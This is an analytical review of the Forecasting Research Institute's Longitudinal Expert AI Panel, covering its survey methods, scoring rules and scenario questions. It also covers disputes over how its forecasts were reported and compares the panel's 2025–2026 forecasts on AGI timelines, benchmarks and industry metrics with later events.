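# The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from its fourth wave onward: methods, forecasts and early outcomes, 2025–2026

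## How the panel works and what each later wave asked

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey in which experts in artificial intelligence (AI), people with a record of accurate forecasting, and members of the US public give numerical forecasts about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research organization that studies how well people predict events, launched it in June 2025. FRI plans to run it for at least three years, with a new survey, or wave, about once a month. A wave usually has five or six questions on one theme, such as AI in science or the risks of AI.

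FRI published the first three waves together on 10 November 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". Earlier surveys of AI researchers had mostly drawn on lists of conference authors, asked them once, and paid them the same regardless of accuracy. A single survey can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. Two surveys of different people can't reliably show it either, since the average may move only because the respondents changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an outside review of the field, suggests that asking the same people again, as a fixed panel does, may help to separate real changes of view from noise.

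### Who is on the panel

By the time of the November paper, 339 experts had completed at least one wave. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The panel also included about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament.

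FRI sought experts whom a policymaker would be likely to consult. It listed highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models, engineers at well-funded AI companies and research staff at think tanks, and it let invitees suggest others. Of the 4,013 people listed, 280 (about 7%) had completed a survey. Referrals and other additions presumably make up the rest of the 339.

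Because the response rate was so low, the results could depend heavily on who chose to answer. About 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about catastrophic AI risk is common, compared with 14% of the people FRI invited. Staff of the top AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. FRI corrects for this by reweighting, which counts some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the invitation list on age, experience, gender, education, continent and these two affiliations. Each of the four fields gets a quarter of the total weight. After the adjustment, lab staff make up 16% of the weighted sample, so each one who answered counts roughly double. Murphy and colleagues found that none of their main results changed much. That is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting only works on recorded traits, so it wouldn't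 correct the results if skeptics declined surveys more often than enthusiasts with the same résumé.

The public sample calls for similar caution. FRI reweights it to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. But most of its members had already stayed in long FRI studies on an online platform, so they are probably more patient than the average American, and perhaps better informed.

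The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2, then by only 4% between Waves 2 and 3. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 8 and Wave 1, which took place about nine months earlier, so changes in their views can be tracked directly.

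### From a question to a settled answer

In Wave 3, for example, FRI asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030 and at earlier dates.

A panelist starts by reading some background, a historical figure and the rules by which FRI will later settle the question. The background here was a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the starting figure on the screen was 2% of work hours. (A later version of that study implied about 4.1%, so everyone was forecasting from a baseline that was probably half the true one.)

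The panelist then gives three numbers, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The panelist thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below the 25th percentile and an even chance of falling below the 50th, which is the median. For a yes-or-no question, the panelist gives a single probability instead. Finally, the panelist writes an explanation, called the rationale. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words in the first three waves.

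FRI then ranks everyone's 50th percentiles and, after weighting, takes the middle one. For 2030 it was 18%, which is what "the median expert predicts 18%" means. The "median expert" may be a different person on each question.

Settling the question, or resolution, comes years later. FRI will look up the share of work hours in a future edition of the St. Louis study, or in a similar study that a panel of experts chooses. It then scores each percentile with a lopsided penalty. Write *q* for the percentile as a fraction, *f* for the forecast and *y* for the outcome:

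- if the outcome is above the forecast, the penalty is *q* × (*y* − *f*);
- if it is below, the penalty is (1 − *q*) × (*f* − *y*).

Suppose someone's 25th percentile was 9%. An outcome of 15% gives a penalty of 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points, while an outcome of 3%, just as far away, gives 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. With these penalties, people do best on average by reporting the percentiles they really believe. The same is true of the Brier score, which FRI uses for probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

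Participants can win accuracy prizes based on these scores, in addition to a flat fee of about $167 a survey for experts, $83 for superforecasters and $8 for the public. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for top performers can tempt people to make extreme forecasts. Higher pay does not seem to have meant more effort, since the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the early surveys and the median expert spent 44.

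### What a median leaves out

A median forecast of 18% can come from a panel whose members closely agree or from one whose members disagree widely. For example, three experts might forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist. Ana thinks it will be either 6% or 12%, Ben 8% or 28%, and Chloe 20% or 40%, each with even odds. Their central forecasts are 9%, 18% and 30%, so the median is 18%. The median could also be 18% if all three were sure of a figure between 17% and 19%.

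Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can be split into the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them, which the headline does not show separately. The experts' individual variances are 9, 100 and 100, an average of about 70. The spread between their central forecasts adds 74. The total variance of the pooled forecast is therefore about 144, of which 48% comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 52% from their disagreement.

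Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement among experts. On the work-hours question, a quarter of experts put their central forecast at 9% or lower and another quarter at 30% or higher. Pooling the experts' full ranges of belief widens the middle half to between 7.3% and 34.6%.

Even the full range of forecasts may not show what the forecasters meant by them. Wave 5 included a question on when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's benchmark of forecasting accuracy, and the superforecasters gave the earliest median date of any group. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects to the label "bullish" because many of the same people had argued in their rationales that the benchmark's design favored AI and that an early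 win would mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in how they are described, but its objection holds because a forecast of when AI will pass a test doesn't show what the forecaster thinks passing would mean.

### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

Most LEAP questions concern one measurable outcome. For the general pace of progress, FRI wrote three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. They cover only capability, so an existing robot counts even if regulators keep it out of homes. To count, a capability must cost no more than a 2025 professional's salary for the same working time and be about as reliable as people who do the job for a living.

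| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews; few workable new ideas on hard problems | Autonomous labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | Years of research shrink to days, weeks or months; tailor-made cancer cures |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
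| Customer service | Resolves most complaints, alongside human staff | Can replace nearly the whole team | No human worker outperforms AI |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable with ordinary editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | The same, 99.9% safer than human drivers, and off-road |
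| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home at human speed, unaided | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Panelists choose the scenario that fits best overall, so a world with brilliant software and clumsy robots still has to go somewhere.

The slow scenario assumes more progress than its name suggests. Murphy and colleagues summarize it as a plateau close to current levels, but the full text includes robots that load dishwashers and AI that handles half of all day-long freelance coding jobs. Critics objected in November 2025 that FRI had offered nothing slower. An FRI researcher answered that "best match" also covers any world with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario. Both replies are fair, but they also mean that people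 can pick "slow" while picturing quite different worlds.

In Waves 9 and 10, the Forecasting Research Institute used the scenarios as conditions. Panelists forecast an outcome supposing that AI progress had been slow, then again supposing that it had been rapid. These conditional forecasts don't indicate how likely each scenario is, since someone who thinks rapid progress nearly impossible can still estimate its effects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's paper on Wave 9, describes the slow scenario as one where AI is "merely a capable assistant to human workers". That scenario still includes a fair amount of progress, so the difference between the "slow" and "rapid" forecasts doesn't measure the effect of rapid progress compared with none.

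### Panel-vote questions and the 23% dispute

No statistical agency will report whether AI progress was slow, moderate or rapid, so FRI made the question scorable by asking panelists in Wave 1 to predict a vote. They estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. FRI will hold that vote in December 2030 and compare the results with the predictions. On average, the experts predicted that 28% would choose slow and 23% would choose rapid, which leaves about half for moderate.

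Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% *chance* of a world closest to the rapid scenario. Within two weeks, critics on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

A panelist's prediction of the vote can be far from her own probability of rapid progress, *p*. If she expects a share *a* of the panel to vote "rapid" when rapid progress happens, and a share *b* to vote that way when it doesn't, the vote share she should predict, on average, is *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*. If she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct in either case (*a* = 100%, *b* = 0), an answer of 23% means a 23% probability. If she expects 90% and 10%, the same answer implies a probability of about 16%. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate,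 but expects 23% of the panel to vote "rapid", also answers 23% while giving rapid progress no chance.

The critics also worried that panelists might not have answered the question as written. The question ran to more than three pages, nearly all of it scenario text, and one superforecaster who took part said he had simply given his own probability. The concern was plausible, since FRI had already thrown out a Wave 3 question on AI in schools that forecasters understood in opposite ways.

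By 2 December 2025 FRI had corrected the paper and its own forum post, which now described the figure as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question itself, arguing that they can count votes and score predictions of them, which they can't do with private opinions about the pace of progress. They also argued that the error did little to weaken the paper's five main findings. That seems right for four of them. The other, that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, depended more on this question, though forecasts about jobs also supported it.

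The correction fixed the wording, but we still can't tell what each panelist had in mind. The 23% is best read loosely, as a sign that experts expected a minority to choose "rapid". Wave 8's question about artificial general intelligence is clearer, since FRI asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that it exists. The answer is therefore a probability, though still one about the panel's judgment.

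### The waves after November 2025

Wave 4 opened ten days after the paper came out. The table covers Waves 4 to 10. Wave 10 closed in July 2026, and FRI has probably collected more waves since, because the schedule is monthly.

| Wave | Theme | Answers collected | Results released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI research and development | 20 November – 20 December 2025 | After 20 December 2025 |
| 5 | Security and geopolitics (inferred) | Before 23 February 2026 | 23 February 2026 |
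| 6 | Economic effects of AI (inferred) | Before 20 April 2026 | By June 2026 |
| 7 | Robotics (inferred) | Before 20 April 2026 | By June 2026 |
| 8 | Long-run capabilities and impact | 20 April – 11 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 |
| 9 | Risks | 19 May – 10 June 2026 | After 12 June 2026 |
| 10 | Benefits | 16 June – 7 July 2026 | After 7 July 2026 |

The themes of Waves 5 to 7 are inferred from the order of a list. In its Wave 8 post, dated 2 June, the Forecasting Research Institute listed the recent themes as robotics, economic effects, security and geopolitics, and AI research and development. AI research and development was the theme of Wave 4, so the list seems to run backward in time. That would make security and geopolitics the theme of Wave 5, economic effects the theme of Wave 6, and robotics the theme of Wave 7.

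The questions in each wave range more widely than the theme labels suggest. For Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a hard coding benchmark, but also entry-level hiring at large technology companies, company value per employee and the capacity of giant data centers. Wave 8 was the first to repeat an earlier question, on how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. It also added questions on the length of software tasks AI can complete and on whether AI will make people better or worse at thinking creatively.

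The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) intended Waves 9 and 10 as counterparts. The Wave 9 questions covered mass-casualty catastrophes, smaller AI disasters, cybercrime losses, democratic backsliding and government limits on the release of AI models. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports Wave 10 forecasts of deaths from three infectious diseases, US life expectancy, economic growth, life satisfaction, and how much chatbot users would want to be paid to go a month without AI.

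## Long-run expectations in 2026 and how they changed since 2025

Most LEAP waves consist of new questions, so few forecasts can be compared with earlier versions. The first exception was the question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, which FRI asked in Wave 1 and repeated about nine months later in Wave 8. The risk and benefit questions of Waves 9 and 10 have no counterparts in the first three waves, though Murphy and colleagues plan to ask many of the early questions again.

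### AI's impact by 2040

The repeated question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. It ranks technologies by their impact on society, much as the original Richter scale ranks earthquakes. Panelists divide 100% among six levels:

- Level 5, technology of the month, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers
- Level 6, technology of the year, such as the VCR
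- Level 7, technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media
- Level 8, technology of the century, such as electricity or cars
- Level 9, technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the wheel
- Level 10, an event that defines an epoch, such as the rise of humans

Multiplying each level by its probability and adding up the results gives a panelist's expected level. Someone torn evenly between Levels 7 and 8, for example, has an expected level of 7.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for matched panelists, the people who answered in both waves:

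| | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters' expectations changed the most, and nearly matched those the experts had held nine months earlier. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's gap with experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and its gap with superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

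The level that people thought most likely also rose. Among matched experts, the share who thought Level 8 most likely grew from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from Level 7, chosen by 38% in 2025, to Level 8, chosen by 43% in 2026.

### How solid the shift is

Comparing only matched panelists prevents changes in the panel's membership from being mistaken for changes in panelists' views. In the full sample, where both can affect the results, the probability experts gave to Level 8 or higher rose from 63% in 2025 to 70% in 2026, and to Level 9 or higher from 32% to 35%.

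Matching also has a drawback, however, because it covers only 264 experts and superforecasters, about two thirds of the roughly 400 on the panel in November 2025. People who stay with a monthly survey for nine months may well follow AI more closely than those who drop out, and they may update their forecasts more readily.

A second problem is that averaging the levels gives every step equal weight, although the scale is roughly logarithmic and each step up multiplies the impact. Suppose each step multiplies it by ten, though FRI's question doesn't fix a figure. One panelist moves 20 percentage points of probability from Level 7 to Level 8, and another moves 10 points from Level 7 to Level 9. Both raise their expected level by 0.20. But if a Level 7 technology has an impact of 1, the first panelist has added 0.20 × 9 = 1.8 to the expected impact and the second has added 0.10 × 99 = 9.9, more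 than five times as much. So the averages show which way opinion moved, but not how much more impact people now expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of individual participants ended up within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. It isn't clear whether these shares include the public. The 74% could include many people who changed their view noticeably, because one level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, and is more than the gap between the average expert and the average member of the public.

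Nearly as many people made large moves down as up. Some of them must have changed their minds, but much of this movement is probably noise. Few people remember the exact percentages they gave nine months earlier, and someone who estimates the chances from scratch can easily reach a different number. Random moves in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the average of a large group.

The matched comparison probably includes no more than 53 superforecasters, because their published percentages on another Wave 8 question correspond to 37 and 27 people out of 53. In a group that size, ten people each moving up two levels would account for nearly all of the 0.39 rise. The experts' shift is smaller but should be more reliable, since it is based on roughly 210 people or more. FRI's summary has no margin of error for either shift.

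FRI regards the question as inherently subjective and won't determine which answers were right. In Wave 1, it offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful rationales instead of rewarding accuracy. Panelists may also interpret the question differently, because FRI asks them to rate AI's "net impact" without explaining whether harms should count against benefits.

The Wave 8 summary doesn't explain why panelists changed their forecasts, but the 2025 rationales that Murphy and colleagues collected suggest points on which they could change their minds. Panelists disagreed even about AI's impact at the time. Those with low forecasts often put it at Level 5 or 6, and one described AI as an extension of the internet. Most of those with high forecasts thought AI had already passed Level 6, and a few argued for Level 8. Panelists also disagreed about the speed of adoption. Optimists pointed out that AI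 was spreading faster than earlier technologies, while a skeptic replied that computers had taken about 25 years to change much.

In the full sample, experts took about seven percentage points away from Level 7 and below, and more than half of that went to Level 8. These figures fit reasonably well with one possible explanation, that nine more months of watching people use AI may have weakened the case for the lowest forecasts without persuading anyone that AI will rival the invention of farming.

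### When panelists expect AGI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, FRI's summary of Wave 8, reports an update about the size of AI's impact, not its timing. The first three waves had no question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, so Wave 8 provides a baseline for later comparisons but doesn't measure a change.

AGI has many definitions. In Wave 8 it meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

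- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it does better than a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This is a high bar, since a system that beat nearly every lawyer and programmer but struggled with the work of architects would fail it. An AI that a company kept for its own use wouldn't count either. However, a footnote in the same summary defines the date as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote has no cost limit, and top human performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Panelists probably used the longer definition, which is much more precise, but the difference could matter for anyone quoting the dates.

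Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

It is easy to shorten this to "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050", which is wrong. Take an imaginary forecaster who holds all of the expert medians. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the vote never goes that way this century, so each of her conditional probabilities has to be multiplied by 0.8:

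| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Her overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. For someone who gave the superforecasters' median answers, the same calculation produces a 40% chance by 2047. There may be no real panelist who holds this combination of views, and to find the panel's true median, FRI would have to multiply each person's answers together separately.

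FRI has committed to running LEAP for at least three years, but half of the expected dates are more than two decades away, and many of today's panelists will have retired or died by then. Unless FRI keeps recruiting replacements for decades, the panel will never vote on most of these forecasts. People might also take years to agree that AGI had arrived, in which case panelists expect the technology itself somewhat earlier than the dates they forecast.

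### The rapid scenario and the obstacles to AGI

In the same wave, FRI asked when its rapid scenario would come about and which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary includes no results for either question. The best available evidence on both comes from the 2025 question about how the panel would vote in 2030. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, superforecasters expected 14% and the public expected 26%. These shares don't give a date, so they can't serve as a baseline for the Wave 8 timing question.

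Ordinary Americans were not cautious on every question, however. They expected more votes for the rapid-progress scenario than the experts did, but less impact on society. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since the scenarios describe what AI can do and the Richter question is about what it changes.

The rapid scenario differs from AGI as FRI defines it, although one expert wrote in 2025 that the scenario "essentially describes AGI". The scenario requires robots that can do plumbing, while FRI's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows a higher cost, so AGI could easily come first. Robotics was also the obstacle that panelists agreed on most in 2025, and one roboticist doubted that better AI "brains" would help much with sensors and communication delays.

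The other main obstacles to general progress that skeptics cited were energy, computing costs, a lack of good training data and poor reliability. Many believed that current AI methods would have to be replaced by quite different ones. Those who expected rapid progress thought that heavy investment would overcome the shortages and that AI might begin to improve itself.

Some of the disagreement had little to do with evidence. Two panelists cited the same trend from METR, an organization that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. Both concluded that AI would be doing weeks or months of human work by about 2030. One saw this as a sign of rapid progress, and the other thought it "mostly seems like the moderate progress world".

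### Whether AI will be good for people

Wave 8 also included questions about whether AI's effects over the next 20 years will be good or bad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these shares of each group:

| Panelists who expect that… | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
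| People will get better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | Not given | 36.9% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

FRI's summary has no figures for the question on creative thinking. There are no earlier answers to compare with any of these, so they can't show whether people have become more or less hopeful.

The public is clearly more pessimistic than the other two groups, and slightly more of them expect people to get worse at making difficult decisions (39%) than better. But experts are divided too, as more than 40% did not predict a positive effect on the country. On relationships, experts are about as pessimistic as the public, while superforecasters differ from both.

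Among the experts, 57.5% expect AI to be good for the US, and 68.4% expect it to make people worse at forming close relationships. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least about 26% of experts must expect both.

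## Near-term forecasts of AI capabilities and the AI industry, compared with events

Several LEAP questions have dates in 2026 or concern milestones that AI has already come close to, though the forecasts for 2040 and later will stay open for years. On the capability questions, AI has mostly advanced faster than the median panelist expected. The industry questions from Wave 4 are harder to judge so far.

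### Hard programming problems

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In Wave 4, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of its "Hard" problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Later problem sets may be harder, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more regardless. The experts' median for 2026 is therefore at least 19 percentage points too low. Their median for 2030 will be correct only if no model beats GPT-5.2's score by the end of that year.

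That score represents 5 problems solved out of 15, according to an unsigned note below FRI's post, so each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points. With so few problems, the model's long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58% (a 95% interval). According to the note, the jump was also smaller than it looks. When FRI wrote the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, and GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. This is a fair point about AI as a whole, but FRI asked about the best single model, whose count rose from one to five.

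Some panelists had expected much more. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

### The length of software tasks

METR measures a software task by how long a skilled person would need for it. The Wave 8 questions concerned the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time (its 80% time horizon), and the Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

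| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which 8 hours is as likely as not | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast and 24 minutes below the superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year left. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen the new result, so it may have influenced a few of the forecasts.

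The 2026 question stays open until the end of the year. It asks for the longest horizon any model achieves, so the answer can't fall below the 3 hours 6 minutes already measured unless METR revises that result. METR's more widely quoted figures can't be used to settle the question because they use a 50% success rate, which gives longer horizons than the question's stricter threshold.

The eight-hour forecasts look more doubtful. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. Reaching 8 hours at the end of 2030 would mean the 80% horizon doubled only about once every 41 months, and reaching it in 2028, the superforecasters' date, would mean it doubled about once every 23 months. Both rates look slow, given that a single model had just doubled the record.

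### ForecastBench and whether a tie counts

In Wave 5, FRI asked when AI would beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The superforecasting company Good Judgment objected that FRI's blog post had left out a passage in the full report about panelists' doubts. The omission mattered, because the doubts were quite specific:

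- The human baseline comes from a single round in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty.
- Many questions concern weather, sports or finance, where access to data may help more than judgment.
- FRI tests several AI systems every two weeks, and one could eventually pass by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

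Not all superforecasters thought the test was too easy. One expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

In July 2026, less than five months after the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released the Wave 5 results, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The others included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

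"Statistically indistinguishable" means here that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. FRI tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others, all well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The data are also consistent with a modest gap, particularly because the superforecasters' accuracy is a two-year-old estimate.

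The question requires AI to beat the baseline, so parity isn't enough. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) says the results fit parity better than outperformance, so the question is best treated as open. But AI systems have moved ahead on parts of the test. On a preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions rank above superforecasters on questions that FRI generates automatically from data such as stock prices. Cassi's system also ranks above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, many of which concern one-off events. If FRI settles the question by rank alone, a small lead on the whole test would be enough, even if it could be due to luck.

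The lead on market questions is the more surprising of the two. When Good Judgment wrote about Wave 5, the best AI entrant's error score on those questions was almost 50% higher than the superforecasters' (0.59 against 0.40). But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that the new lead doesn't mean much. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series. AI systems may also be copying the market prices that FRI shows them. In earlier FRI research, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated with those prices at 0.994.

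An independent analysis gives this suspicion some support. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had received. As of 11 August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for having tested 527 forecasters. (With that many tests, some will look impressive by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 527, which leaves about 0.01%.) A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. So Cassi's system may have done little more than follow the market, but the superforecasters hadn't clearly improved on the market either.

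Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 baseline understates superforecasters' ability because they worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams and update their forecasts, and in the experiments Good Judgment cites, teams beat individuals. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s. Interest rates are a narrow subject, but the complaint about working conditions is a good one. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline but might not let participants work in teams.

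### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take an expert hours or days. In Wave 1, FRI asked panelists to forecast the highest score AI would reach by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031, and told them the best so far was 19%. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who is not a typical skeptic, had himself forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

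The rules that Murphy and colleagues set out for settling the LEAP question cover only the three easier tiers of FrontierMath problems, as these stood in April 2025. In 2026 the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, and scores rose, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The latest score therefore can't be used to settle the question. If the problems change, FRI must try to have leading models tested on the original version. If that is impossible, it will consult at least three outside experts.

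On the original version, a model could lose marks for correct answers. If every error were a wrong answer in the official key, and the errors were spread evenly across the tiers, someone who solved every problem correctly would score about 58%. The actual maximum is probably higher, since some errors may not have affected the answer. Still, someone who predicted 60% for 2028 could win an accuracy prize even though AI had nearly solved the corrected benchmark.

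### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In Wave 2, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve it, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

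Forecasts varied widely around these medians. A quarter of experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. According to LEAP's Wave 2 report, optimists often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Skeptics doubted that AI could invent new concepts. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

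On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

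The event that panelists were forecasting has, in substance, happened, but FRI's rules also require the Clay Institute to credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. For an assisted proof, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the proof would probably have been impossible without it. The specialists will probably agree, since Alpöge describes Claude as having "far outpaced" him near the end in Zvi Mowshowitz's account, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

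The timing is less certain. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, and the gap was more than seven years for the one problem solved earlier. If the institute confirmed the proof only when it awarded the prize, the 2027 question would settle as "no", and so would the 2030 question if the wait were again seven years. If it confirms the proof sooner, both could settle as "yes".

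This makes a large difference to the scores. Someone who gave a 10% chance for 2027 gets a Brier penalty of 0.81 if the answer is "yes" and 0.01 if it is "no". The same proof could make the median expert look badly wrong or almost perfect, depending on when a prize committee makes an announcement. A "yes" wouldn't prove that 10% was a foolish estimate, because one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen.

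### Robots and cybercrime

Panelists were more pessimistic about AI's difficulty with the physical world than about some of its other limitations. In Wave 2 they predicted what share of the panel's experts would say at the end of 2030 that various limitations were serious. The median expert predicted 50% for difficulty with the physical world and 20% for lack of long-term memory. The middle half of the forecasts about the physical world ran from 30% to 75%, and members of the public gave lower figures than the experts. One optimist argued that a Waymo robotaxi is "basically a robot on wheels" and that navigation was therefore manageable. A more pessimistic panelist pointed out that robots need training data from real homes and workplaces, which developers can only collect by putting robots there.

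In Wave 9, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. Losses had grown by about 27% a year since 2022, and another year at that rate would bring them to almost $27 billion, between the two forecasts. The FBI's 2026 figure will be an early check, but which forecast should be scored depends on how fast AI progresses by 2030.

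### Money, buildings and jobs

Forecasts on Wave 4's AI industry questions were less dramatic than those on its technical questions. The first forecast dates for data-center capacity, company value and hiring fall in 2026, and the medians below are for 2030 or later, so it is too early to score them.

| | Starting point | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of giant data centers, end of 2030 | 36 GW (2024) | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
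| Top AI companies' value per employee, end of 2030 | $14.2 million (third quarter of 2025) | $20 million | Not given | Not given |
| Year by which three tiny $10 billion companies are as likely as not | Not given | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Junior share of new hires at 15 top technology companies, end of 2040 | 7% | 7.8% | 10% | Not given |

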